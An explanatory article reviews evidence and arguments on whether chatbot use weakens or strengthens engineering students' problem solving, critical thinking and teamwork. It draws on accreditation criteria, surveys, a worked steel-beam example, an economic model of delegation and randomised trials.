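# Whether Generative AI Erodes or Builds Engineering Students' Skills

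## What skills are at stake, and how did the dispute begin?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to a written request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, and engineering students were using it for coursework within months. A student can paste in a problem about beams or circuits and get back a worked solution, or ask for an explanation and then solve the problem alone. Teachers, students and researchers disagree about how this help affects the skills an engineering degree is meant to build. Some expect it to produce graduates who cannot reason without a machine, while others see it as a private tutor for every student. The dispute is mostly about critical thinking, problem solving and teamwork, but also about how capable students feel and how much they want to learn.

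### What an engineering degree has to deliver

ABET, the American body that accredits engineering degrees, publishes a list of abilities that every accredited programme must develop. It calls them student outcomes. Under ABET's *2026-2027 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), the version now in force, a graduate must be able to:

1. find, frame and solve complex engineering problems with the help of science and mathematics;
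2. design things that meet a stated need, with regard for safety and for wider social, environmental and economic effects;
3. communicate with different audiences;
4. recognise ethical and professional duties and make informed judgments about them;
5. work well in a team that shares leadership, plans its tasks and meets its objectives;
6. run experiments, interpret the data and use engineering judgment to reach conclusions;
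7. acquire new knowledge when a job calls for it, and apply it.

The skills at stake are competencies, which are abilities that a programme commits to developing and that a graduate can use in new situations. A good homework mark is at best indirect evidence of a competency.

Outside the United States, the common reference is the Washington Accord, a 1989 agreement under which national accrediting bodies recognise one another's engineering degrees. The International Engineering Alliance's *Washington Accord* page lists 25 full signatories. The alliance sets out eleven graduate attributes, several of which bear directly on AI. Graduates should analyse complex problems from first principles. They should be able to choose and use modern engineering and IT tools and recognise the tools' limitations, as careful use of a chatbot requires. They should also work effectively both alone and in diverse,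 multidisciplinary teams. Critical thinking comes under lifelong learning, alongside adaptability to new technologies. The alliance's *Graduate Attributes and Professional Competences* (2021), which contains the full text, describes the attributes as a shared benchmark, but each signatory still sets its own standard.

Neither list has changed much since chatbots arrived. The alliance approved version 4 of its attributes in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Japanese delegate 神田 (2025), in *IEAM2025 (International Engineering Alliance Meetings 2025) 概要報告*, still listed version 4 after the alliance's June 2025 meetings. ABET has edited only the teamwork outcome. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2024* called for a "collaborative and inclusive environment" in that outcome and recommended a mix of backgrounds, skills or perspectives in its definition of a team. The *Criteria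 for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2025* removed the words "and inclusive" and the recommendation. The engineering amendments on ABET's *Proposed Changes* page for 2026 concern the curriculum criterion and the special criteria for chemical and environmental programmes. They would not change the seven outcomes and do not mention AI.

That silence is partly deliberate. In a statement on AI, ABET says that it will not prescribe whether or how programmes govern the technology, though its commissions may add AI topics to their criteria. In July 2026 the computing commission approved a proposal to make responsible use of AI a required topic in computing degrees, according to CSAB, the lead society for ABET's software engineering criteria. A final decision is due in autumn 2027. For engineering degrees the obligation is the same as in 2022, and each programme has to work out for itself how chatbots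 affect it.

### The skills, in one exercise

Suppose Ines, a second-year civil engineering student, has to choose a steel beam for a standard exercise. The beam spans 6 metres between two simple supports and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre, including its own weight.

**Problem solving** is finding a workable way to meet a need without being given the method. Ines has to recognise that the load bends the beam most at mid-span and calculate the bending moment there. For an even load *w* on a span *L*, this is *wL*²/8, which here is 45 kilonewton-metres. If the steel's allowable stress is 165 newtons per square millimetre, she needs a cross-section with a section modulus (a measure of resistance to bending) of at least 273 cubic centimetres. She then looks for one in a table.

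**Critical thinking** is weighing evidence, assumptions and alternatives before accepting a claim or a solution. Suppose a chatbot or a classmate proposes a standard European I-section 240 millimetres deep. Its section modulus is 324 cubic centimetres, so it is strong enough, and the calculation is correct. But the brief also limits the sag to 1/360 of the span, about 17 millimetres, and this beam would sag about 21. Ines catches the problem only if she asks whether the beam meets requirements other than strength. The next size up, 270 millimetres deep, would sag about 14 millimetres and pass.

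**Teamwork** is working with other people towards a common goal, which includes planning, dividing the work and settling conflicts. If Ines is one of four students designing a whole floor, her deeper beam takes up 30 millimetres of space that a teammate has already given to the ventilation ducts. Besides doing their own calculations, the students have to notice the clash, raise it and agree on a change.

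The beam exercise is much easier than the problems accreditors call complex. ABET counts a problem as complex if it has features such as conflicting technical issues, no obvious solution, or no existing code that covers it. The International Engineering Alliance places exercises that students can solve in a standard way at its lowest level, among the "well-defined" problems it associates with technicians. Students practise on such exercises because complex problems contain many of them. So a study that finds students getting better or worse at textbook exercises has measured part of the first ABET outcome. It doesn't show how far the result extends to open-ended design, where the effect may well differ.

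Similarly, the phrase "critical thinking" appears nowhere in ABET's seven outcomes, although outcomes 4 and 6 both require judgment. Researchers who want to measure it have to choose their own definition and test, so two studies of "critical thinking" may measure different things.

Two more terms describe a student's attitude to the work. **Self-efficacy** is a person's belief that they can do a given kind of task. Ines has high self-efficacy for beam design if she expects to manage the next beam, whether or not she is right. A chatbot could plausibly raise that belief without raising her ability. **Intrinsic motivation** is the wish to do something for its own sake. Ines has it if she tries a third beam section, with no marks on offer, because she wants to see how the sag changes. Neither accreditation list includes these two as outcomes, but they matter here because students who feel incapable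 or bored tend to practise less.

### With the chatbot and without it

In October, Ines does the beam exercise at home with a chatbot open and hands in a correct design. This shows her **assisted performance**, which is how well she does the task while AI is available. In December, she designs a beam for a different span in an exam room, using a calculator, a formula sheet and a table of steel sections. This shows her **unaided performance**, which is how well she does the task without AI but with the ordinary tools of the trade.

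The two can move in opposite directions. Ines's homework marks might rise from 65 to 90 in the term she starts using a chatbot while her exam mark falls, and a teacher who sees only the homework would conclude that she is learning faster. García-Sabater (2026) makes a related distinction in engineering education between observable behaviour and the knowledge behind it, including whether that knowledge transfers. He argues that most current AI tools optimise the behaviour.

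How she used the chatbot in October also matters. If she pasted in the brief and copied out the answer, that was **delegation**, because the AI did the work she was meant to do. If she worked out the bending moment herself and asked why sag needs a separate check, that was **tutoring use**. Both involve some **cognitive offloading**, which means handing mental work to an outside aid, as people also do with calculators and shopping lists. Which use is easier depends on the software. An **ordinary chatbot** is a general-purpose assistant that gives the full answer on request. A **scaffolded tutor** is an AI tool that a teacher or developer has set up to give hints and ask questions while holding back the full answer.

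Suppose Ines fails the December exam. She may have been able to design beams a year ago, and passed an exam on it, but lost the skill after letting the chatbot do every beam since. This is **erosion**. Or she may have first met beams this October and let the chatbot do all the practice that would have taught her. This is **failure to develop**. Her exam script may look the same in both cases, and only an earlier unaided test can distinguish them. The remedy probably differs too, since a lapsed skill may need only a refresher, while a missing one needs teaching from the start. People often use "deskilling" for both. Undergraduates are mostly learning things for the first time, so failure to develop is the more likely danger for them, and a study of experienced engineers losing their skills would not settle whether it happens.

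### How to tell whether the chatbot did it

Even a clear drop in Ines's marks would not show that AI caused it, because the December exam may have been harder. Comparing students who use chatbots with students who don't is also unreliable, because students choose whether to use them. Struggling students may turn to chatbots more, in which case users would score lower even if the tool did them no harm. If the keenest students adopt chatbots first, the comparison would be biased the other way.

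A **randomised experiment** deals with this by taking the choice away from students. Suppose 200 students are learning beam design. A computer randomly picks 100 of them to use a chatbot for the practice exercises. The other 100 practise without it and form the **control group**, which shows what would have happened without the chatbot. Because chance alone decided the groups, they should start out roughly alike in ability, keenness and everything else, including things nobody measured. All 200 then take the same test without AI. If the average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause.

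Different studies use different tests, so researchers usually convert the gap into an **effect size in SD**, where SD stands for standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

effect size = (average of the AI group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If the chatbot group averages 62 points, the control group averages 68, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is −6 ÷ 15, or −0.4 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student in the chatbot group would score higher than about 34% of the control group, compared with 50% for an average control student. The same six-point gap would be a larger effect, −0.6 SD, in a class of very similar students with a standard deviation of 10.

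Sample size matters a great deal in single-course trials. With 100 students in each group, chance alone typically shifts the result by about 0.14 SD in either direction, so a result of −0.4 SD is hard to attribute to chance. With 15 in each group, the typical shift is about 0.37 SD, so the same result could easily be due to chance.

### The question reaches an engineering faculty

Nobody had results of this kind in early 2023, but researchers could ask people what they expected. In March 2023, a team at Texas A&M University led by Kristi Shryock, an engineering professor, emailed one survey to all students and another to all faculty and staff, with extra emails to faculty and staff in the college of engineering. *Generative AI Perceptions* (Amani, White and colleagues, 2023) reported the first four weeks of answers, from 813 students and 243 faculty and staff. About four in five respondents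 in each group came from engineering (647 students and 189 employees). Only 101 of the 243 employees were faculty, and most of the rest were academic staff who advised students or taught non-credit courses for freshmen.

In both surveys, respondents rated how ChatGPT would affect the same eight things, each on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Three were skills that the team took from earlier research on engineering competencies: critical thinking, problem solving and teamwork. The other five were self-efficacy, test anxiety (unease before, during or after exams), academic performance, intrinsic motivation and student engagement (how involved students are in their own learning).

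Students and faculty and staff all expected the most harm to critical thinking and problem solving, but students were much more hopeful about academic performance. Amani and colleagues reported the order of the items without their average ratings, so it is impossible to tell how pessimistic either group was, or whether other items were rated almost as harmful.

Students expected both better academic performance and weaker thinking. These could both happen if marks come largely from work that students do with AI, since AI can raise those marks whether or not the students' own skills improve. The team did not offer this explanation, but some respondents' comments come close to it. One employee wrote that ChatGPT "enables self-learning but simultaneously reduces critical thinking". One student had adopted it "as my own personal tutor", and another worried that students would take "the easy way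 out" and leave with degrees worth less.

In the student sample, 73% had an account and had used ChatGPT, against 64% of faculty and staff. The student figure includes anyone who had tried it once, a few months after its release, so it should not be used to estimate how many engineering students use AI in 2026. Students commonly used it to ask technical or general questions, to have concepts explained, or out of curiosity. Solving homework made up 5% of the answers when students described themselves and over 11% when they described their peers. For essays, the figures were 4% and 11%. Students could choose several answers, so these percentages appear to be shares of all answers rather than of students, and the ratio between them is more informative than their levels. Either students under-reported how much they had ChatGPT do their own work or they overestimated how much their peers did,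 and the survey cannot distinguish the two.

Cheating worried the employees at least as much as lost skills did. The share who thought students were somewhat or extremely likely to break the university's honour code rose from 35% before ChatGPT to 55% afterwards. Yet many of them also saw promise in the tool, and they chose personalised learning and instant feedback much more often than any other likely benefit for students.

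A second report, *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (White, Balart et al., 2024), used a slightly larger count from the same survey, with 835 students and 248 faculty and staff. Separately, it had faculty grade ChatGPT's attempts at engineering coursework. Among faculty respondents to the survey, 46.7% felt comfortable with students using ChatGPT in their courses and 34.3% felt uncomfortable, with relatively few in between.

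To see what lay behind the split, White and colleagues mapped which answers tended to occur together. They linked pairs of answers that correlated strongly enough to make chance an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01), then ran a standard method for finding clusters in the resulting network. It produced six, which they condensed into three camps:

- **Acceptance**: faculty who embraced ChatGPT. The core of this camp knew the tool, had accounts and thought it good for engineering education.
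- **Opposition**: faculty who rejected it. Some knew ChatGPT well and objected mainly because of cheating. Others had no account, knew less about it, and disapproved of outside resources generally.
- **Fence sitters**: faculty who leaned slightly towards acceptance without a firm opinion.

The acceptance camp was the largest. The three labels loosely summarise a messy network, and the team had a stake in acceptance. It was developing a programme to help faculty adapt to disruptive tools, and the paper discusses how to move the other two camps towards acceptance. Still, the division within the opposition matters because the two groups have different concerns. A supervised exam might satisfy a teacher who objects to cheating. A teacher who thinks that students stop reasoning when they have a chatbot would want to know what they can do in that exam, and whether they could have done better without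 the chatbot in the months before it.

The Texas A&M survey could not settle that question, because it measured expectations at one university, among people who chose to reply, when the free version of ChatGPT could not read a diagram. The agreement between students and teachers gives some reason to take the worry seriously, but both groups were guessing about a tool that most of them had known for only weeks or months. Two years later, in *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Developing Durable Skills*, Balart, Uy Tesy and Shryock (2025) reviewed research from 2023 and 2024 on whether generative AI helps engineering students develop skills such as critical thinking and collaboration. They found many proposals and promising tools, but few studies that quantified the effect and very little research that followed students over time.

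## Why might a chatbot weaken these skills, and why might it strengthen them?

Pessimists and optimists agree that a chatbot takes over work a student would otherwise do, but they disagree about what the student would have gained from doing it.

### How the help could weaken a skill

A student who solves a beam problem alone has to recall a formula, choose between methods and notice her own mistakes. If she offloads all of that to a chatbot, she gets a solution but practises none of those skills. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, showed a simple version of this in the laboratory. Their 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several pictures per look, or look back more often and remember less each time. Half the students had to wait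 two seconds each time they looked at the original. Those students looked back less and copied less efficiently, but they remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test.

In a second experiment, warning students about the test did not remove the penalty for offloading. But in a third, students who had to offload as much as possible and knew a test was coming made up for almost all of the penalty. The intention to learn can apparently offset the effect of offloading, but not reliably. Remembering pictures is also very different from designing beams. Habit is another concern. *Get the unbalance right*, which reviews earlier experiments, reports that people tend to offload more than they need to, and even more once someone has allowed it.

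Some of the effort a chatbot saves is what psychologists call a **desirable difficulty**, which slows practice down but makes the learning last. Recalling a method from memory instead of rereading it is one example. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that such effort is part of how skill forms, so an assistant that removes it by default also removes some of the learning. Evidence for this comes from Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure", which *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) applies to AI in university mathematics. Groups that struggled with problems unaided produced worse solutions than well-supported groups but learned more, even on the type of problem that the supported groups had practised. Kapur's students worked in groups and got proper instruction after the struggle, so the result is not a reason to leave students stuck.

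Ines, the civil engineering student from the beam exercise, might first guess that the beam bends most at its supports. She draws the diagram, finds that the bending moment there is zero, and works out why it peaks in the middle. If a chatbot gives her the right formula at the start, she doesn't make the wrong guess or learn why it was wrong. She may well prefer getting the formula right away. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) notes that students often take effort as a sign that they are learning badly, and so choose activities that feel easy.

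A chatbot may also weaken critical thinking through **automation bias**, the habit of accepting a machine's output with little scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people in aviation and monitoring work miss problems that an automated system failed to flag and act on its wrong advice. The report also cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

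Students seem badly placed to resist this bias. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, reviewed research on automation for engineering educators and concluded that novices rely on machines too much while experts rely on them too little. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), the AI errors that computer engineering students reported catching were mostly in coding and technical topics, where they already knew the material. Nobody can count the errors they missed, but flawed reasoning in an unfamiliar subject is much harder to spot than a made-up reference. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes the same pattern in physics, where learners often recognise a mistake in a simple calculation but adopt one in a harder problem. Since a degree consists largely of unfamiliar material, the bias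 would be strongest where students most need to check the AI's answers.

Finally, a fluent answer can make a student feel that she understands more than she does. Computing instructors interviewed for *To Police or to Guide* (2026) described students who could make sense of AI-written code and took this as proof that they had learned the concept. *Generativism* (2026) connects this to a 2002 finding that people overestimate how deeply they understand how things work. This feeling can lead a student to stop practicing too soon. If Ines thinks she has understood the worked solution, she closes the laptop, even though she would do another beam problem if she knew how little she had learned. This part of the argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on teachers' impressions and older psychology research, which are weaker evidence than a test of what students can do.

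### How the same help could strengthen it

Optimists argue that studying without AI is often inefficient. Students get stuck when the lecture notes skip a step or the textbook uses different symbols, and they may wait days for the next office hour. A chatbot can explain the missing step immediately, then explain it again with a different example. There is good reason to expect sound explanations to help, because human tutoring does. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a pooled gain of 0.29 SD from structured human tutoring programmes, though those were for schoolchildren.

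A chatbot also gives feedback sooner. Suppose Ines treats the evenly spread load as if it all acted at mid-span, which doubles the bending moment from 45 to 90 kilonewton-metres. If her marked work comes back two weeks later, she may have repeated the mistake in ten problems by then. A chatbot that reads her working can point out the mistake after the first problem.

The feedback has to be correct, and whether it is depends on the model. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested language models as tutors on trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that engineering students analyse in introductory statics. The leading models almost always confirmed correct student work. Others rejected correct solutions in up to half of cases, including on problems they had solved correctly themselves. Prompt feedback from one of these models could lead a student to abandon a correct answer.

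Another argument is that AI frees time and attention for higher-level work. Working memory is limited, and *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) points out that handing part of a task to AI can free some of it. If Ines does not have to search steel tables, she could compare three floor layouts instead of finishing one. According to Osano, university mathematics could then concentrate on turning messy situations into solvable problems, judging whether an answer is plausible, criticising arguments and finding errors.

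But that judgment may depend on the routine work. Someone who has never calculated a bending moment has little reason to suspect one that is ten times too large. Osano leaves open whether this dependence is a fixed fact about learning or a result of how mathematics has always been taught. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) gives a similar example: satellite navigation reduces drivers' mental effort but also makes it harder for them to learn the area.

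The optimists have a stronger case about the time students lose when stuck. John Sweller, who founded cognitive load theory, found that novices searching blindly for a solution can fill their working memory without building any organised knowledge, so he recommended giving them worked examples. A student who spends two hours stuck on a sign convention probably learns nothing from it. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, describe an earlier study in which software engineering students benefited when they tried first and then used AI to clarify a concept or get past an obstacle. They ran into trouble when they used it during initial learning, or for complex programs they lacked the foundations to build.

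Sweller's followers and Kapur's still disagree about how much a novice should struggle, but Osano points out that neither group thinks handing over a finished solution is enough. A worked example helps if the student explains the steps to herself and then solves something similar, and failure helps if the student did the struggling. So the disagreement about chatbots is really over which work they remove in practice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) uses the term "answer offloading" for handing over the work that a task is meant to train. Whether a request counts as answer offloading depends on the exercise. Asking a chatbot for a beam's section modulus is harmless in an exercise on choosing beams, but defeats the purpose of an exercise on calculating section moduli.

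### Is a chatbot like a calculator?

People who think the worry is overblown often point to the pocket calculator. Rodriguez Louro (2025) reports in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words" and compared the reaction to it with the alarm over calculators.

The calculator's record in schools is reassuring. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 research reports and found that using calculators alongside traditional teaching improved the average student's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except Grade 4, where sustained use appeared to damage them. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) added 53 later studies. On tests taken without calculators, which are the relevant measure here, students who had learned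 with them were better at problem solving and at least as good at basic operations. But Ellington had too little data to say whether the skills lasted or carried over to new kinds of problem.

Research on calculators gives less support to the argument that saving students routine work leads them to do higher-level work. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, found clear benefits for computation, especially when students could use calculators in the test, but minimal benefits for understanding concepts.

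The calculator analogy does show that offloading part of a task need not weaken the person who does it. Osano thinks calculators were safe because students had built the basics first and because the tool covered only a small part of the work. Hembree's Grade 4 result fits the first condition only loosely, since the younger grades showed no such damage. Chatbots don't meet the second condition. A calculator will multiply out *wL*²/8, but Ines has to know that this is the formula, that the supports are simple and that sag needs a separate check. A chatbot will do all of that from a photograph of the question. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. A student who uses a calculator still plans the solution and judges the result, while one who pastes a word problem into a chatbot and copies back the answer can skip both. Lodge, Yang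 and colleagues (2023), in *It's not like a calculator*, likewise concluded that calculators are a poor guide to how generative AI will affect learning.

Osano adds that the two tools also differ in reliability, since a calculator is dependable within its narrow range while a chatbot can be wrong in confident, well-written prose. This objection is now much weaker for textbook exercises. The leading models in *TrussTutor-Bench* solved two-dimensional trusses so well that their solving ability no longer seems to limit them as tutors. That makes the difference in scope more important, because the more dependable the full solution is, the less reason a student has to work any of it out.

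### A model of the student's choice

Listing mechanisms does not show which of them will win. Contractor and Reyes, two economists at Middlebury College, built a small mathematical model to explain an experiment in which undergraduates who could use AI while studying did better on later unaided tests. In the model, a student writing an essay divides her effort between research, *r*, which covers reading and searching, and writing, *w*, which covers drafting, editing and taking notes. Both produce knowledge, *K*:

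K = θr·r + θw·w

Here θr and θw are the amounts of knowledge that a unit of each kind of effort yields. The quality of the essay is *w* + φ*K*, where φ is how much of her knowledge shows on the page. She values each unit of knowledge at ωK and each unit of essay quality at ωQ. Doing *x* units of either kind of effort subtracts *x*²/(2μ) from that value, so each extra unit subtracts more than the last. A higher μ makes effort easier. She picks the *r* and *w* that leave her with the most value.

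If all these parameters equal 1, a unit of research gives her one unit of knowledge, which is worth 1 for its own sake and 1 more because it improves the essay. With these costs, she adds effort to each task until the amount equals the value of one more unit, so she does 2 units of research. A unit of writing is worth the same 2, plus 1 for improving the essay directly, so she does 3 units of writing. Her knowledge is 2 + 3 = 5.

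AI can change this in two ways. Tutoring raises the return on research from θr to θr + τ, because a student who can ask questions gets more out of each page. With delegation, the AI writes her essay, so her own work no longer affects its quality, and her only reason to work is the value she places on knowledge itself. If she delegates without tutoring, each unit of effort is worth only 1 to her, so she does 1 unit of each kind and *K* falls from 5 to 2.

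Now let τ be 0.5. If she writes the essay herself, each unit of research yields 1.5 units of knowledge worth 2 each. She therefore does 3 units of research and ends with 1.5 × 3 + 3 = 7.5. If she delegates, she does 1.5 units of research and 1 of writing, and ends with 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25.

| Tutoring gain (τ) | Knowledge if she does the work | Knowledge if she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
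| 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 11 | 5 |

A student who delegates the essay gets back to 5, her level without AI, only when τ is 1 and tutoring has doubled the return on research. Even then, she knows less than half of what she would have known had she used the same tutor and written the essay herself. The gap between the columns grows as the tutor improves, because a student who delegates has less reason to use the tutor. Contractor and Reyes chose these values for an illustrative graph, so the break-even point is not a forecast for real students.

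The model also covers the decision to delegate. With every other parameter at 1 and no tutoring gain (τ = 0), the student's own essay has a quality of 3 + 5 = 8. She delegates if the quality of the AI's essay plus the value of the time she saves is at least 5.5, so she will hand in something worse than her own work because it takes much less effort. With τ at 0.5, the threshold rises to about 7.4, since good tutoring makes doing the work more rewarding. If τ stays at zero but she values knowledge twice as much, the threshold rises to 8.5. A supervised exam could have that effect, because her knowledge would then earn marks directly.

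### From an essay to a problem set

In an engineering problem set, the equivalent of research is reading the notes, studying worked examples and asking why a method applies, and the equivalent of writing is drawing the free-body diagram, choosing equations, calculating and checking. The homework mark corresponds to essay quality.

Delegation is probably more harmful in engineering than in essay writing. Engineering students learn much of their problem solving by solving problems, so θw may well be larger than it is for an essay. If it is 2 and everything else stays at 1, a student without AI reaches *K* = 12, and one who delegates without tutoring reaches 5. To break even, tutoring would have to multiply the return on research by about 2.8 rather than 2.

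Delegation is also more tempting, because the AI's solution to a standard exercise may earn full marks. The homework mark is then weak evidence of *K*. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, where early access to AI help in a proof-based mathematics course raised homework scores without a detectable gain on the exam. Tutoring is also harder to distinguish from delegation. If the hard part of a truss problem is deciding where to cut it, a chatbot that suggests the cut as a "hint" leaves the student little of the reasoning to do.

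For engineers, the model's biggest omission is learning to check AI output, which a graduate who works with AI will do constantly. Osano distinguishes checks that are quick and self-contained from those that need nearly as much competence as doing the work. Ines can confirm in seconds that her two support reactions add up to the beam's total load of 60 kilonewtons, but she has no such check for whether the real connections behave like simple supports. Osano says students should delegate only what they can verify independently. Students might learn more than the model predicts if they carefully check the work they delegate, but they might never learn to check it if they start delegating before they are able to.

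The model leaves out some of the pessimists' mechanisms as well. The tutoring gain cannot be negative, so an explanation never does harm by being wrong or by being so complete that the student stops thinking. Desirable difficulties are also missing, because a unit of effort yields the same knowledge whether the student struggles or reads easily. Finally, the student in the model knows exactly how much she is learning. A student who mistook a fluent answer for understanding would stop too early, or delegate because she thought she had nothing left to learn.

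The model also covers only a single assignment, whereas topics in an engineering course build on each other. A student who has a chatbot do the problem set on bending moments in week 3 will find the one on deflection in week 5 harder to do herself, because it assumes she can calculate bending moments. The chatbot's solution will be as easy to get as before.

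## Do people solve problems worse on their own after using an ordinary chatbot?

The experiments have had mixed results. In two sets of randomised trials, people who had used an ordinary chatbot did worse than a control group once they no longer had access to it, but in another trial they did better. Two much larger studies of students' everyday work point towards harm, but they could not randomise who used AI.

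### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, as they learned to use Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several jobs at once. None of them had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. All of them had written instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution on request.

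Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The chatbot group averaged about 50% and the control group about 67%, a gap of 0.738 SD. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin, who did the work at the AI company Anthropic, call the gap 17%, by which they mean percentage points. The chatbot group's score was about a quarter lower than the control group's. The raw marks they report give a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.

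The programmers with the chatbot finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily have been chance, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The chatbot had clearly saved time in a 20-person pilot, where the control group lost time to ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment, so its result shows only that the chatbot saved little time on the part of the work that was new.

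The control group hit more errors, with a median of three per person against one in the chatbot group. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin conclude that the control group probably learned by fixing errors on their own. This fits the argument for desirable difficulties, but it remains an interpretation because the experiment did not vary the number of errors people met.

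They also watched the screen recordings and described six ways of using the chatbot, which cover 24 of its 26 users:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
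| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked follow-up questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, close to the control group, and the 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers, or more curious about Trio, to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from just two people.

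Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less. The control group scored higher at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show much about novices. The experiment is evidence that people who already knew how to program failed to develop skill with a new tool, but it did not test whether they became any worse at Python.

### Fractions and reading, with the chatbot suddenly gone

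*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 American adults from an online research platform. The first experiment used 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without losing money, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

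| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But someone with the chatbot could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. More weak solvers therefore remained in the AI group, which would make AI look harmful even if it had no effect.

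The repeat experiment fixed this with a pretest. All 667 recruits tried three easy problems without help before anyone saw the chatbot, and the team dropped those who got none right. The exclusions were nearly equal, at 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so that both groups lost something. The gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 SD (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was not statistically significant (p = 0.239).

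The better of the two fractions experiments shows a small loss of accuracy and no clear loss of persistence. The reading experiment gives stronger evidence of a loss of persistence. In it, people answered five questions about pairs of short texts with the chatbot and three without it. The AI group skipped more questions (p = 0.008), although the team counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

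In the repeat experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the chatbot, solved 89%, which was 12 points more than the control group. All the groups had done similarly well on the pretest. AI help cannot explain the difference between the non-users and the control group, because both had done almost all their practice unaided. Determination might explain it, and might also explain some of the gap between the people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

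Some of the gap may come from lack of practice, since participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just done a dozen problems by hand, and one of the three test problems was a repeat from the practice set. Liu and colleagues suggest two other causes. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder, and people who never struggle alone may not learn what they can do. The team did not test either idea. Because the test came immediately, the experiments also cannot show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

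### An experiment in which chatbot users learned more

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the spring of 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an assigned topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Few knew much about their topic beforehand. A random half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open. All the students then answered five questions without help. A week later they came back and, again without help, answered ten more questions and wrote another essay, which they had not known about in advance.

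The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the control group, which averaged 56.3% (a gain of 0.28 SD, p = 0.021). A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the control average of 50.0% (0.21 SD, p = 0.068), and their unaided essays were better by 0.24 SD (p = 0.083). The later results miss the conventional threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.05, so the lasting gain is likely but not firmly established. These figures include the roughly 30% of students who had access to AI but didn't use it. For those who did use it, Contractor and Reyes estimate gains of about 0.41 SD on the immediate test and 0.30 SD after a week.

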